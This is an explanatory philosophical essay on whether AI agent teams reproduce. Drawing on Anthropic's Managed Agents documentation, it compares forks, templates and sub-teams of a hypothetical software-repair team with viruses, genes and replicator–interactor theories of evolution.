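# What counts as reproduction of an AI agent team

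## AI agent teams and the three kinds of reproducer

An AI agent is a language model that has instructions, tools and a working memory, so that it can carry out a task over many steps. An agent team is several agents with assigned roles that work on shared tasks and pass work to each other under fixed rules. The files that specify a team are short, and anyone who has them can copy them. Owners copy a team that works well and then change the copy. Users start their own teams from a published pattern, and some teams set up other teams to help with a job.

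Whether a successful AI agent team can literally have offspring depends on what reproduction is. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, by the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2009), develops an account of reproduction meant to cover aspens, lichens, viruses and marmosets. That account is broad enough to try applying to an agent team, though rival accounts classify the same cases differently.

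### What an agent team consists of

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, runs a service called Managed Agents. In May 2026 it announced, in *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), that developers could use the service to run several agents together. The service is a convenient example because Anthropic documents in some detail which parts of a team it stores and which last only as long as the work does.

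The basic unit is a stored agent, which Anthropic's *Define your agent* describes as a reusable, versioned configuration. It specifies the model, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before anything else), the tools, the connections to outside services, and "skills", which are packaged instructions for particular jobs. To make a team, a developer writes a configuration for a lead agent and lists in it the other agents the lead may hand work to. The worked example in Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* has three text files, one each for an engineering lead, a reviewer and a test writer. The reviewer's instructions are a single sentence, "You are a code reviewer."

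The list can name up to 20 different agents. The lead may run several copies of each, with at most 25 agents running or waiting beneath it. It may also list itself, so that copies of the lead do some of the work. When the owner saves the lead, the service fixes the version of every agent on the list, so a later edit to the reviewer's file does not affect the team until the owner also updates the lead. By default, the lead can also create an agent when it hands out a task. Such an "inline" agent uses the lead's model, tools and skills, and the service does not save a file for it. An agent on the list cannot have a list of its own.

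All of that is stored text, and nothing happens until someone starts a session, which Anthropic's *Start a session* defines as an agent instance within an environment. The environment determines where the agent runs. During a session, the team's members share one sandbox (a closed-off computer workspace), with one set of files and one set of credentials. Each member keeps its own conversation history, so if the lead returns to a coder it called earlier, the coder still has everything from its previous turns. The owner may replace the lead's model or instructions for one session only, so a running team can differ from its stored configuration from the start. The stored agent doesn't change, and the service records which agent and version the altered session came from.

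It is less clear when a session stops than when it starts. According to Anthropic's *Session operations*, a session goes idle when it completes its work, but it can start working again later. The owner can archive it, which keeps the history but blocks new messages, or delete it, which permanently removes the record, the sandbox and every file the session produced. The stored agents and memory stores survive deletion. The memory stores need explaining because they complicate what follows.

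A memory store is a collection of text documents that agents read and write like ordinary files. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that a new session starts with a fresh context. Transcripts of earlier sessions stay in storage until the owner deletes them, but they aren't loaded into the new session's starting context. Memory stores carry lessons from one session to the next. The owner attaches a store when starting a session, so the store is not part of the stored agent, and one store can serve many sessions. Several agents can work on the same store at once, and Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* adds that owners can export its contents as files.

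Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an experimental team feature that divides this information differently. Its "team config" file holds only running state, such as session identifiers and the current list of members. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the program deletes that file when the session ends but leaves the task list on the user's disk. Reusable role descriptions are kept in separate files. Claude Code therefore keeps the roles after a session but not the make-up of the team, whereas the lead's file in Managed Agents preserves both.

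An owner who speaks of "the team" may mean the configuration, which is text, or the running team, which is the agents currently at work, with their histories and unfinished files. Strictly speaking, the memory store is part of neither.

### A repair team and four ways of copying it

A hypothetical team of five agents repairs software for a small company: a lead, two coders, a tester and a reviewer. The lead reads a bug report and gives it to one of the coders, the coder passes a repair to the tester, and the tester passes it to the reviewer, which can send it back. Four files specify the team, because both coders run from the same file. Over some months, the agents have also filled a shared memory store with notes on which tests fail even when the code works and which past repairs broke something elsewhere.

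Four things happen to this team.

The owner forks the configuration. She copies the four files, attaches a new and empty memory store, and rewrites the copy bit by bit to suit a second product. Both teams go on running. (She could have attached the old store to the new team as well, and then the two teams would read and write the same notes. In the example she does not.)

She also publishes a template, which is the same set of files without the company's details. Strangers start teams from it, each supplying a codebase and credentials. The owner's running team takes no part in these starts, and the template works just as well if that team is idle or she has deleted its sessions.

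Then the lead finds a repair that is too big for one coder and sets up a sub-team of two coders and a tester. It writes new instructions for them rather than copying a file. In Managed Agents the three would be inline agents, which use the lead's model and tools, and they would work in the lead's sandbox. An attached memory store is a folder in that sandbox, so they could read and add to the notes that the original five use. The lead could instead write a small program, which Anthropic calls a "workflow", that runs many agents in phases and combines their results. The service would then archive each agent's thread by the end of the run. Either way, the sub-team has no stored configuration, and it could not have a lead with agents of its own, because delegation goes only one level deep. That would require software that permits deeper nesting.

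Last, an outside developer finds the public files, copies them, and runs them on another company's model without asking the owner, who may never find out. The text is still the owner's, but a model she didn't choose reads it and writes the repairs, using the developer's closest equivalents to her tools.

| | Fork | Team from the template | Sub-team | Outside copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role instructions | Same text at first | Same text, minus the company's details | New text, by the lead | Same text as the template |
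| Rules for passing work | Same at first | Same | New, by the lead | Same |
| Model | Same | Same by default | The lead's | Different |
| Tools | Same | Same list | The lead's | Nearest equivalents |
| Credentials | The owner's | The user's | The owner's | The developer's |
| Memory store | New and empty | New and empty | The original team's | New and empty |
| Workspace and files in progress | New | New | The original team's | New |
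| Earlier conversation histories | None | None | None | None |
| Stored configuration of its own | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Of the four cases, the sub-team shares the least text with the original team and the most of nearly everything else. The new team receives no conversation histories in any of the four, so if a team's identity consisted of what its members have said to one another, none of these copying events would pass any of it on.

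### The starting definition of reproduction

Godfrey-Smith starts with a definition close to common sense. Reproduction is the production of a new individual, caused mainly by one or more specific existing individuals of the same kind, broadly understood.

The first clause requires a new individual, which excludes growth. If the owner of the repair team adds a third coder, she still has one team, though a bigger one. The second clause excludes new individuals without definite parents. If an engineer reads the files of twenty teams and then writes a twenty-first from scratch, the new team may draw on so many of the earlier ones that no particular team was its main source. The third clause requires the new individual to be of the same kind as its parents, which excludes waste and artefacts. The repair team produces patches and test reports all day, but these are not its offspring because they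 are not teams.

Godfrey-Smith calls this a shallow but reasonable beginning, and shows that every clause has problems even within biology. Hundreds or thousands of seemingly separate aspen trees, scattered over many acres, may have grown from one root system, and botanists have argued for decades about whether a plant that spreads this way has reproduced or just grown. The causal clause is hard to apply when a parent determines the form of its offspring but supplies none of the matter, as a retrovirus does (he calls this formal reproduction). Requiring parent and offspring to be the same kind of thing is also a problem, because in some species they look nothing alike. A leafy fern sheds spores that grow into small, flat, heart-shaped plants, and the leafy form returns only when those plants reproduce.

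He takes a permissive view because he wants a notion of reproduction that serves evolutionary theory, and evolution can start with many untidy processes. If a strawberry plant puts out runners, and the new plants vary, differ in how many runners they put out themselves, and pass on their differences, then the conditions for Darwinian change are met, whatever we call the process.

Godfrey-Smith says the three criteria could apply to non-biological things, so asking about software does not stretch his account. In *Individuals*, a later chapter on the same questions, he lists artefacts and ideas among the things one can apply the evolutionary test to. He also holds that reproduction is about particular things rather than types, so two bacteria with matching genes are still two bacteria. By the same reasoning, two running teams are two things even when their files are identical, so being unaltered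 does not disqualify a fork from counting as reproduction.

The account does require some idea of who came from whom, and roughly where one individual begins and another ends. We can usually see where an organism of a familiar size begins and ends. With an agent team, we first have to choose whether the individual is the configuration or the running team. If it is the configuration, a fork adds a new individual when the owner saves the copied files, even if nobody ever runs them. If it is the running team, the new individual arrives when somebody starts a session, and the saved files are at most a stage on the way. But then every further session from the same files is also a candidate, and a company that starts a fresh session each morning would have a new team each day without having copied anything. Neither option is absurd, and the definition alone does not determine which to use.

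### Simple, collective and scaffolded reproducers

Godfrey-Smith sorts things that reproduce into three basic kinds, according to where the machinery of reproduction is and what the reproducing thing is made of.

A cell is the standard example of a *simple reproducer*. Like all living things, it depends on its surroundings for energy and raw materials, but it uses its own machinery to copy its genetic material and divide in two.

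A *scaffolded reproducer* relies on machinery outside itself to reproduce. A virus, for example, has to enter a cell and induce it to copy the viral genetic material and make protein coats for new virus particles. Genes are also scaffolded reproducers. DNA molecules have parents and offspring in a clear enough sense, but the cell copies them.

*Collective reproducers* are made up of simple reproducers, or of smaller collectives made up of simple reproducers. An animal is a collective of cells, each of which comes from the division of an earlier cell, and the whole animal reproduces too. A honey-bee colony is a collective of bees, which are themselves collectives of cells.

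Godfrey-Smith says there are no sharp boundaries between the three kinds of reproducer. His example is the eukaryotic cell, the kind with a nucleus that plants and animals have. By the definition above, it should be a simple reproducer. But it contains mitochondria, the small bodies that handle respiration, which descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. They have lost most of their genes to the nucleus but still multiply inside the cell on a schedule that is partly their own, so the cell also has some features of a collective. Godfrey-Smith allows that there may be a better scheme. He holds more firmly that the living world contains many modes of reproduction and that they gradually merge into other things.

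How we classify an agent team largely determines what evidence would show that it reproduces. Each kind of reproducer raises its own problems, and tests that are useful for one may be useless for another. For collectives, Godfrey-Smith asks whether a new generation passes through a narrow stage, whether only some members can found a new collective, and how closely the members depend on one another. He doubts that these questions help with viruses or single cells.

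An agent team is hard to classify. Its members have different jobs, as an animal's cells do, but people and software outside the team do the copying, as a host cell does for a virus. A collective reproducer is also, by definition, made up at the lowest level of simple reproducers, which have their own machinery for making more of their kind. It is unclear whether the team's members have such machinery. The lead agent in Managed Agents can call for copies of itself, but the service starts them and supplies the model they run on. The team's classification depends partly on whether this is closer to a cell drawing energy from its surroundings or to a virus using a cell's equipment.

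### Why the number of offspring has to wait

Godfrey-Smith observes that evolutionary biology increasingly became a counting science, and its counts rest on assumptions about when there is a new thing and when there is only more of the old one. Biologists worked out most of the mathematics with people and fruit flies in mind, where the difference is obvious. To find out whether selection acts on other kinds of things, we check whether they vary, whether they pass on their traits when they reproduce, and whether some reproduce more than others. The last check requires counting offspring, so it depends on first defining what counts as an offspring.

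Evolution can happen within groups and between them at the same time. Much may change within groups while whole groups occasionally die out or split. Or the members of each group may be alike, so that most of the important change happens between groups. Biologists use "multilevel selection" in two senses. In multilevel selection of the second kind, a group's fitness is the number of offspring *groups* it produces. This sense applies when people say that one agent team is fitter than another and mean that more teams descend from it.

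In multilevel selection of the first kind, a group's fitness is the number of offspring *members* it produces. A team that produced many new agents would have high fitness in this sense even if those agents never formed a new team.

The second kind of counting also requires that a team be able to have more than one offspring. Godfrey-Smith gives the example of a caterpillar, which loses much of its old body and in some sense starts again when it becomes a butterfly, but can only ever yield one butterfly. When things only replace one another one for one, differences in fitness can arise only if the population keeps shrinking. An owner who edits her team's files and restarts it in place of the old one has likewise replaced one team with another. All four events in the example leave the original in place and add something beside it, so they at least meet this requirement.

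The choice of what to count as offspring can change which team appears fitter. Suppose the repair team has one fork and users have started thirty teams from its template, while a rival team has four forks and no template. The rival is four times as fit if only forks count, but the repair team leads by thirty-one to four if the teams started from its template also count as its offspring.

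## The view that a copied team is a scaffolded reproducer

The strongest case for calling a forked team an offspring classes it as a scaffolded reproducer, along with viruses and genes. Godfrey-Smith doesn't make this claim. The argument extends his categories to agent teams, while his own cases come mostly from biology. It starts by ruling out the collective reproducer, the category that a team seems to fit best.

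### Why an agent team is not a collective reproducer

In Godfrey-Smith's sense of the word, at least some parts of a collective can reproduce, and they do so "largely via their own resources" rather than through the coordinated activity of the whole. *Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* gives the human body as an example, since muscle cells produce more muscle cells and the whole body can also give rise to another body. The inhabitants of a city reproduce too, but the community they form does not. An agent team looks like a collective because it has several members and a division of labour, but these are not enough under this definition, since everything alive has parts.

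The city fails because nothing reproduces at the upper level, whereas an agent team's problem is at the lower level. When the repair team's lead calls in the second coder, the service looks up the coder's file, opens a new conversation history, puts the instructions at the top and runs the model on it. The first coder contributes nothing to this, and the second would start the same way if the first had never run.

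Even if the model counts as part of the agent, the coder still relies on outside machinery to be copied. The model produces everything the coder writes, but the software around the model reads the file and starts the new coder. Neither coder makes a new model, since both run on one that the provider already has in place. An agent that could copy its own model and software onto another machine would be a different case, but the repair team has no such member.

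So the members of an ordinary team are not simple reproducers. Because a collective reproducer must have simple reproducers at its lowest level, the team is not a collective reproducer, however well its members work together.

It may still be a reproducer of another kind. *Individuals* counts both genes and chromosomes as scaffolded reproducers, and a chromosome contains many genes, so a scaffolded reproducer can have parts that are scaffolded reproducers too. The repair team's four files, which the owner copies together, could be related to one another in much the same way. ("Scaffolded" here describes how a thing gets made. "Ecological scaffolding", in which the surroundings make groups behave like reproducing units, is a separate idea.)

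### Reproduction in which the parent supplies no matter

Godfrey-Smith's examples of formal reproduction are the best answer to the worry that the old team produces nothing if outside machinery does all the copying. In each example, a parent determines some or all of the structure of its offspring but supplies none of the matter.

A retrovirus, such as HIV, carries its genetic material as RNA. When it infects a cell, the cell acquires a DNA version of the viral sequence. Later the cell transcribes that DNA back into RNA and makes the proteins for the coats of new virus particles. The cell supplies the materials. A bit of the old particle might end up in a new one by accident, but Godfrey-Smith points out that the process doesn't depend on this. Small variations in the parent still pass reliably to its offspring, and retroviruses clearly evolve.

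Another of his examples, the LINE transposon, is a stretch of DNA that can multiply within a genome. The cell transcribes it into RNA and uses that RNA to make two proteins. These bind to the RNA, carry it back into the nucleus, cut a chromosome and copy the sequence into the gap. The old copy stays where it was. The transposon is also copied whenever the cell replicates its DNA. The two strands separate and each serves as the template for a new one, so each resulting molecule contains half of the original's matter. The transposon therefore has some descendants that contain part of its matter and others that contain none, which makes it hard to argue that only the first sort are real descendants.

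The prion is a weaker case. It is an abnormally folded protein that can induce other proteins with the same amino acid sequence to fold the same way, as happens in mad cow disease. We can speak of a parent prion and an offspring prion, since the first is responsible for the shape of the second. But the second protein already existed, and the prion changed only how it was folded. Godfrey-Smith calls this a very dubious case of reproduction because it looks more like transformation.

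We can use his doubt about prions to sort cases of copying. If an engineer pastes the repair team's reviewer instructions into a team that another company already runs, one feature has spread to an existing team, much as a prion's fold spreads to an existing protein. A fork creates a new set of files, and at first everything in them comes from the original.

A prion reproduces by reshaping proteins that already exist. A fork also uses a model that already exists, but instructing the model to act as a reviewer doesn't change it. The model can serve many other teams at the same time, and it is the same after the session stops as it was before. The session adds new conversation histories and a new workspace. The model's role is closer to that of the cell's protein-making equipment, which reads a viral sequence without turning into a virus.

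### A fork beside a retrovirus

The owner of the repair team begins by copying four text files. Her computer writes the same characters in another place and leaves the originals unchanged. The matching step in an infection is the writing of the viral sequence into the cell's DNA. Both steps put a second record of the sequence where some machinery can use it, but neither produces a new working team or virus yet, and the copied files can sit unused for a month.

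Then something has to read the copy. The infected cell transcribes the viral DNA and makes proteins from the resulting RNA. For the fork, the service reads the lead's file when the owner starts a session. The file contains the lead's instructions, the model to use and the other agents the lead may call.

The cell builds the new virus particle from the cell's own raw materials. The service similarly builds the new running team: it sets up a sandbox and starts the lead, then starts the coders, the tester and the reviewer as the lead hands them work. The service provides the processor time and storage, and the owner provides the empty memory store. The original team supplies none of this and may be working on another bug at the time. But the new team gets its structure from the original files. If the original reviewer's instructions had been stricter, the new reviewer's would be stricter too.

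The comparison with a virus is loose because a virus particle starts its own copying by infecting a cell, whereas the repair team waits for its owner to decide. A gene is a better comparison in this respect, since it does not invade anything and the cell copies it along with the rest of the DNA. It is also common for a person to decide what gets copied. All Red Delicious apple trees derive from one tree in Iowa, and growers have propagated the champagne grape Pinot meunier from cuttings for hundreds of years. These plants are not scaffolded reproducers, because a cutting grows by itself once planted, but nobody thinks the grower's choice breaks the line of descent from the old plant to the new one.

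The more important mismatch is that a retrovirus carries its RNA inside the particle, whereas the repair team's files are stored outside the running team. The owner could delete every session and still fork the team the next day. The team's agents don't write the files that specify them, so the files and the running team aren't two stages of one life cycle like the two forms of a fern, each of which produces the other. At most, the agents' good repairs gave the owner a reason to copy the files. The argument therefore works best if the parent is the original configuration and the offspring is the copied one. On this reading, the offspring exists once the owner saves the copy, and the running team is what the service makes from it. If the parent is instead the running team, we still need to explain how it determined the new team's structure.

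Laboratory-built genomes come closer to a fork than viruses do, because people and machines copy them from a known sequence. Babcock (2019), in *Are synthetic genomes parts of a genetic lineage?*, discusses a project to build the genome of baker's yeast. Researchers join short pieces of DNA into blocks of 750 base pairs and use the blocks to replace the native material bit by bit. The building materials often come from manufacturers. Yeast with one such synthetic chromosome showed no detectable difference in fitness from ordinary yeast. Babcock argues that a whole genome built this way would still belong to the yeast's genetic lineage, because the builders could have got the sequence only from yeast, barring extraordinary luck. Godfrey-Smith likewise accepts that a child could descend from two people through genomes that a computer program had combined.

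Babcock's argument supports only part of the case for forks. It separates lineage, which can continue through information alone, from reproduction, for which Babcock still wants some shared matter. Babcock finds this by treating the researchers and their machines as owners of the raw materials, and hence as parents of a sort. On this view, the repair team's fork would belong to the original team's lineage, but it would remain open whether the original team had reproduced. Godfrey-Smith's account doesn't have this gap because it doesn't require shared matter.

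### Exact copies as offspring

When the owner saves the fork, its files are identical to the original's. Some biologists hold that genetically identical plants are scattered parts of one individual. By the same reasoning, all the unedited copies of a configuration would be one team. The fork would become a second team only after the owner had rewritten enough of it.

Godfrey-Smith rejects the general principle that reproduction requires something genetically new because of what it implies about bacteria. Under that principle, a bacterium that divided without significant mutation would not have reproduced. If one of two strains in a dish survived a toxin and spread while the other did not, that would not count as natural selection. But bacteria do evolve, so the kind of reproduction that matters to evolution can't require genetic novelty. This is why he counts particular things rather than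 types, and why an unedited fork can be an offspring from the start.

Forks can also meet the conditions for Darwinian change that Godfrey-Smith illustrates with strawberry runners. They can vary, differ in how often they are copied, and pass on their differences. Suppose the repair team has two forks, and the owner of the first has added a rule that the reviewer must reject any repair without a new test. Colleagues copy the first fork six times and the second once, without adding or removing the rule. One of the two forks had the rule, and six of their seven copies have it. If colleagues preferred the first fork because of the rule, selection has made the rule more common.

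Forks differ from bacteria in that the owner wrote the rule on purpose, whereas mutations happen by accident. But the conditions require only that copies inherit the variation, regardless of where it comes from.

### Recipes and spreadsheets

A critic could object that this argument counts too many things as reproduction. People copy recipes onto cards and save spreadsheets under new names. If a fork is an offspring, then recipes and spreadsheets seem to reproduce too, and the word "reproduction" would lose most of its meaning.

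Babcock discusses a version of the same objection. The philosophers James Griesemer and Monika Piotrowska point out that nobody thinks a document has reproduced when a photocopier copies it, and they conclude that offspring must share matter with their parents. Babcock also doubts that an account based on information could set a sensible minimum for how much has to be copied. Scientists might copy 99 per cent of a yeast genome and generate the rest at random, or copy 1 per cent and guess the other 99. The fork raises the same difficulty, because its owner keeps rewriting it until perhaps only the rules for passing work are left.

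A defender of Godfrey-Smith can reply by admitting that copied files multiply in some weak sense and then asking how far they form a Darwinian population. Godfrey-Smith starts from populations rather than individuals and assesses how Darwinian they are on several scales. In a 2011 review of Godfrey-Smith's book, the philosopher Daniel Dennett lists five of these scales: fidelity of heredity (*H*), abundance of variation (*V*), competition over reproduction (*α*), smoothness of the fitness landscape (*C*) and dependence of success on intrinsic character (*S*).

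Fidelity matters because, if copying is too poor, useful traits disappear faster than they can build up. Computers copy files almost perfectly. For comparison, Godfrey-Smith estimates from rounded figures that a human cell picks up about 1.8 single-letter DNA mutations each time it divides. Forks and spreadsheets are both copied with high fidelity, at least until someone edits them. Recipes are harder to judge. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* warns against assuming that a practice is copied faithfully just because it has lasted. A soup may taste the same for a century because every cook adjusts it until it tastes right, regardless of the written recipe.

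Many spreadsheets are copied with too little variation for selection to act on. When thousands of employees save the same expense form and fill in different figures, for example, the form itself hardly changes. Owners fork agent teams in order to change them, so forks should vary more.

Individuals compete, in this sense, when one's success in reproducing affects another's. If ten product groups each want one repair team and choose between two forks, the forks compete. But copying a file takes almost no effort, and a company can keep as many copies as it likes, so forks often don't compete. *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis*, which follows Godfrey-Smith's approach, requires the members of a population to be causally connected, and two forks whose owners never hear of each other may hardly be connected. A fork rewritten for a second product may also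 stop competing with the repair team and start competing with whatever else could look after that product. Similarly, the biologist David Queller, who reviewed the book alongside Dennett, says that a gene that jumps to a new place in the genome no longer competes with the alternatives at its old place.

The fitness landscape is smooth if small changes in an individual make small differences to its reproductive success. A population on a rough landscape tends to get stuck, because no series of small improvements leads to the better designs. Reordering two sentences in the tester's instructions may make little difference, whereas deleting the "not" from "do not approve failing code" could ruin the team. How often small edits have such large effects is an empirical question. An owner can also rewrite a whole file at once, which would help to reach better designs that small improvements don't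 lead to.

The last scale concerns why some individuals reproduce more than others. In Godfrey-Smith's example, lightning strikes one of two very similar individuals, and the other goes on to have a large family. The difference in their success has nothing to do with what they are like. A team's success depends on its intrinsic character if users copy it because its instructions produce good repairs, but on its position if they copy it because it comes first in a list. The expense form scores low again, because people copy it when the finance department tells them to. A single role file might also score low, since it can spread through ten forks because the coders' file next to it is good.

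The expense form is a marginal case on these scales taken together, because its copies hardly vary and it spreads on the finance department's orders. A family of agent teams would be a much better case if owners often edited the teams and chose between them by the quality of their repairs. If someone forks a team only once, the result is a parent and an offspring, which is scarcely a population. Some recipes may do fairly well on these scales, and Godfrey-Smith has no reason to deny it, since he is willing to apply his test to artefacts and ideas.

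This answers the charge that the account treats all copying alike. But the scales measure populations, so they don't rule out counting a single save of a spreadsheet as reproduction, which a critic may still find absurd. The computer scientists Webster and Malcolm instead classify individual reproducers by whether they have a description of themselves and whether they have reproductive machinery, and use this to separate trivial cases from the rest. If we count a team's configuration as part of the team, it arguably has the description but lacks the machinery, while an expense form has neither. The two would then differ even at the first copy.

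Grading everything also carries a risk. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* observes that we can always define "Darwinian" broadly enough to include a cultural case, so we should ask whether doing so is useful. For agent teams, it would be useful if it helped to explain which instructions spread. To find out whether it does, we would need to know whether the teams competed and why people chose the ones they did, as well as who copied whom.

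### Farm animals and outside help

Another objection is that almost everything needs help to reproduce. A dairy cow may have a calf only because a farmer chose the bull, a technician inseminated her and a vet assisted at the birth. If outside help were enough to make something a scaffolded reproducer, cows would be scaffolded reproducers, as viruses are.

Depending on outside conditions is different from depending on outside machinery. A cell needs the right conditions, but *Individuals* places the machinery of reproduction inside the cell. Likewise, the farmer and the vet arrange for the cow to breed and keep things from going wrong, but the fertilised egg divides with its own equipment, inside the cow's body. Without the owner, the service and the model, the repair team is just four text files, which can't copy anything.

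Queller doubts that this distinction matters much. Cowbirds lay their eggs in other birds' nests and leave those birds to raise the young, and figs depend on fig wasps. These species still have their own cellular machinery, so Queller also imagines an animal that takes parts from its prey's cells, such as the ribosomes that make proteins, and uses them. He adds that males are already close to this, because they rely heavily on reproductive machinery that the female has stored in the egg, yet nobody concludes that males are defective participants in evolution.

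Godfrey-Smith replies that he never meant to suggest that scaffolded reproducers were any less Darwinian. HIV is one, and he regards it as a paradigm case of something that evolves. The category is based on where the machinery of reproduction is, not on how well something evolves. Queller's males do make the boundary look blurred, as Godfrey-Smith has always accepted. But the repair team is far from the boundary, because its members do none of the copying or assembly.

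He does think scaffolded reproducers are special in that their ability to reproduce is fragile. A virus cannot reproduce without cells. If Anthropic closed Managed Agents, the repair team's owner could still copy its files, but she could no longer start a team from them there. Like the outside developer, she would have to find another company's model and tools similar enough to the ones she had been using for the instructions to work.

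## Two views on which a copied team is not an offspring

Comparing a fork to a virus works best if the parent is one set of files and the offspring is another. A critic could accept this and conclude that only the files have descendants, while the running team merely affects which files people copy. This objection draws on ideas from the biologist Richard Dawkins and the philosopher David Hull. Griesemer would object that even the files don't reproduce, because he thinks an offspring has to start out as a piece of its parent. He and Piotrowska denied that a photocopied document has reproduced.

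### Replicators and interactors

Dawkins wanted a more general word than "gene" because he thought other things might play the same role in evolution. He chose *replicator*, which he later defined as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), he used *vehicle* for the things that replicators produce and that help them multiply by interacting with the environment. In biology, genes are the replicators and organisms are the most familiar vehicles.

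A gene in this sense is a sequence that can last for many generations, though no single molecule of DNA lasts very long. Dawkins held that an organism can't be a replicator, even though it has young. Sexual reproduction breaks up its combination of genes, and it doesn't generally pass on changes to its body, such as the loss of a leg.

Hull thought the word "vehicle" was too passive and too closely tied to how a body develops from its genes. He preferred *interactor*, which he defined as something that "directly interacts as a cohesive whole with its environment" and thereby affects which replicators multiply. For Hull, selection is a process in which some interactors flourish and others die out, causing some replicators to last longer than others.

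The repair team fits this scheme quite well. Its four files are the replicators, and the running team, which reads the bug reports and writes the repairs, is the interactor. If the people who use the repairs are pleased, the owner copies the files, and the copy is a descendant of the files rather than of the running team. The team that the service starts from the fork is a second interactor.

Dawkins denies that a puppy is a copy of a dog in the way that one gene is a copy of another, but he doesn't deny that dogs have puppies. The claim that a running team has no offspring therefore goes further than his claim about organisms. A reason for going further is that a dog's body makes the eggs or sperm from which the puppies grow, while the running team makes nothing that goes into the fork.

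### Routines and firms

Social scientists have used the same two concepts to describe human organisations. In the 1970s and 1980s, Michael Hannan, John Freeman and their collaborators developed a theory called organisational ecology. They explained the variety of organisations in an industry mainly by which kinds people start and which kinds fail, because they thought established organisations were slow to change.

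The philosophers of biology Thomas Reydon and Markus Scholz argued in 2009 that this theory was not really Darwinian. It defines a population as a set of organisations that share a form, so a firm with an entirely new form falls outside the population, and the population can never evolve. The theory also lacks a mechanism that would make later organisations resemble successful earlier ones. They concluded that populations of organisations lack the properties needed to evolve by natural selection.

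In *Untangling the Conceptual Issues Raised in Reydon and Scholz’s Critique*, Dollimore (2013) accepts their criticisms of the theory but rejects that conclusion. She treats habits, rules and organisational routines as the replicators and firms as the interactors. When a firm does well, its routines spread. Firms then belong to the same population by descent rather than resemblance, so the population can keep changing indefinitely.

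Dollimore also explains why eliminating the worst performers isn't enough. If an owner deletes the worst ten of her twenty teams, the average improves, but she has nothing new to choose from next time. The economists Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen call this "subset selection" and contrast it with "successor selection", in which replication produces a new generation. An owner who forks the best ten teams and edits the copies comes closer to successor selection.

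Replicators are easier to identify in an agent team than in a firm. Scholars still disagree about whether habits, rules or routines are the best candidates in human organisations, and it may be hard to say where one routine ends and another begins. The repair team's instructions, by contrast, are in files that anyone with access can compare letter by letter.

Counting the copies is harder, because the owner's computer makes backups and the service loads the lead's instructions into every new session. In *Memetic Reproduction*, Cao raises a similar problem for memes, Dawkins's word for bits of culture that spread by imitation. Memes aren't tied to any physical form, but we can't treat every new occurrence of one as reproduction. For agent teams, we could count only the copies that somebody runs and changes separately. This sensible rule would include the fork and leave out the backups. But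 it counts a copied file because a separate team results from it, which is awkward for someone who says that only files have descendants.

Dollimore defends the claim that populations of firms can evolve, and she doesn't argue that firms never have offspring. To get from her account to the objection about forks, we have to add that selection can act on things that don't themselves reproduce.

Godfrey-Smith rejects this addition. He discusses it in reply to the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who used the example of bullhorn acacias. These trees grow hollow structures in which ants live, and the ants guard the tree. Sterelny argued that a tree and its ants form an adapted unit, although they reproduce separately. On the replicator view, the pair can be a vehicle for the genes of both species. Godfrey-Smith prefers to say that ants and acacias evolved in separate populations, each of which was part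 of the other's environment. He thinks it is a mistake to call the pair a unit of selection.

If running teams don't reproduce, he would have to say the same about them. Selection would act on configurations, and running a team would show how good its configuration is. A follower of Hull would say that selection acts on the running team and that the files benefit. For the plain fork, the two views differ mostly in wording, since each would count one new set of files. The difference matters more when a running team does well because of something its files don't contain.

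### Hal, the child from a computer

Dawkins's view also suggests that inheritance consists of passing on information, and a file is clearly information. Dennett defends this idea and tested it in 2010 by sending Godfrey-Smith a thought experiment.

Herb and Alice want a baby. They have their genomes sequenced, and a computer program imitates the shuffling of genes that normally happens when eggs and sperm form, then combines the results into a new sequence. A laboratory builds DNA with this sequence and puts it into the nucleus of a human egg, which grows into a child called Hal. No molecule has passed from Herb or Alice to Hal, and the sequence might have been sent to the laboratory by satellite.

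Dennett counts Hal as their biological offspring because information about their genomes caused him to have the genes he has. "Swamp Infant", who has the same genes by cosmic coincidence, is not their child in Dennett's view, because their genomes had nothing to do with it.

Godfrey-Smith agreed that Hal was the offspring of Herb and Alice, but disagreed about why. He wrote that what matters is that structure in the parents leads to similar structure in the next generation, however roundabout the route. A computer could also blend Herb's and Alice's facial features and use the result to build a robot's face. That would show that information processing can re-create structure, but not that ordinary inheritance works that way.

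This reply puzzled Dennett, because re-creating structure seemed to him close to the definition of transmitting information. In his example, an enemy gets hold of our submarine's design. We can say that the information travelled from Bethesda to Baghdad even if we don't know whether a spy copied the blueprints, sent them by radio or memorised them. In his published response, Godfrey-Smith suggests that the spy might instead have smuggled out a distinctive part, from which the enemy's engineers worked out the rest. The engineers would then have re-created the design without receiving a message that encoded it.

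He accepts that genes carry information in the weak sense that clouds carry information about rain, but almost any causal process carries information in this sense. A stronger sense requires something that reads or uses the message, and he thinks it is hard to identify the reader when genes pass from one generation to the next. The reader is much easier to identify in a fork, since the service and the model both read the files. We could therefore agree with Dennett about forks even if he is wrong about biology.

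This doesn't help the critic who says that the original team has no offspring. Hal is an organism, and so a vehicle in Dawkins's scheme, but Dennett still says he has parents. Someone who thinks inheritance is the transmission of information can say the same about a forked team. To deny this, the critic must also claim that only replicators have descendants, and Dennett doesn't apply that claim to Hal.

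### A fork on a different model

A few weeks after the exchange about Hal, the biologist Craig Venter announced that his team had made a bacterium with a laboratory-built genome. Godfrey-Smith sent Dennett the news under the heading "Here is little Hal", but added that this one had "a formal parent and a material parent". The formal parent supplies the genome's structure and the material parent the matter. Godfrey-Smith makes a similar point about Hal in his published reply, where he says that the person who provided the egg is a parent too.

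Suppose the owner forks the repair team and changes the model named in the new files. The original configuration is still the formal parent, since nearly all the text comes from it. The new model looks like a candidate for the material parent, because it strongly influences what the team does, much as the receiving cell affects how a new genome works.

But the cell is a bacterium that becomes another bacterium, whereas the model is not an agent team. The cell also becomes part of the new bacterium, while the model gives none of its matter to the fork and continues to serve other users. The fork therefore has a formal parent but no material parent. If the model counted as a parent, it would be the parent of every team that runs on it, including teams with nothing else in common.

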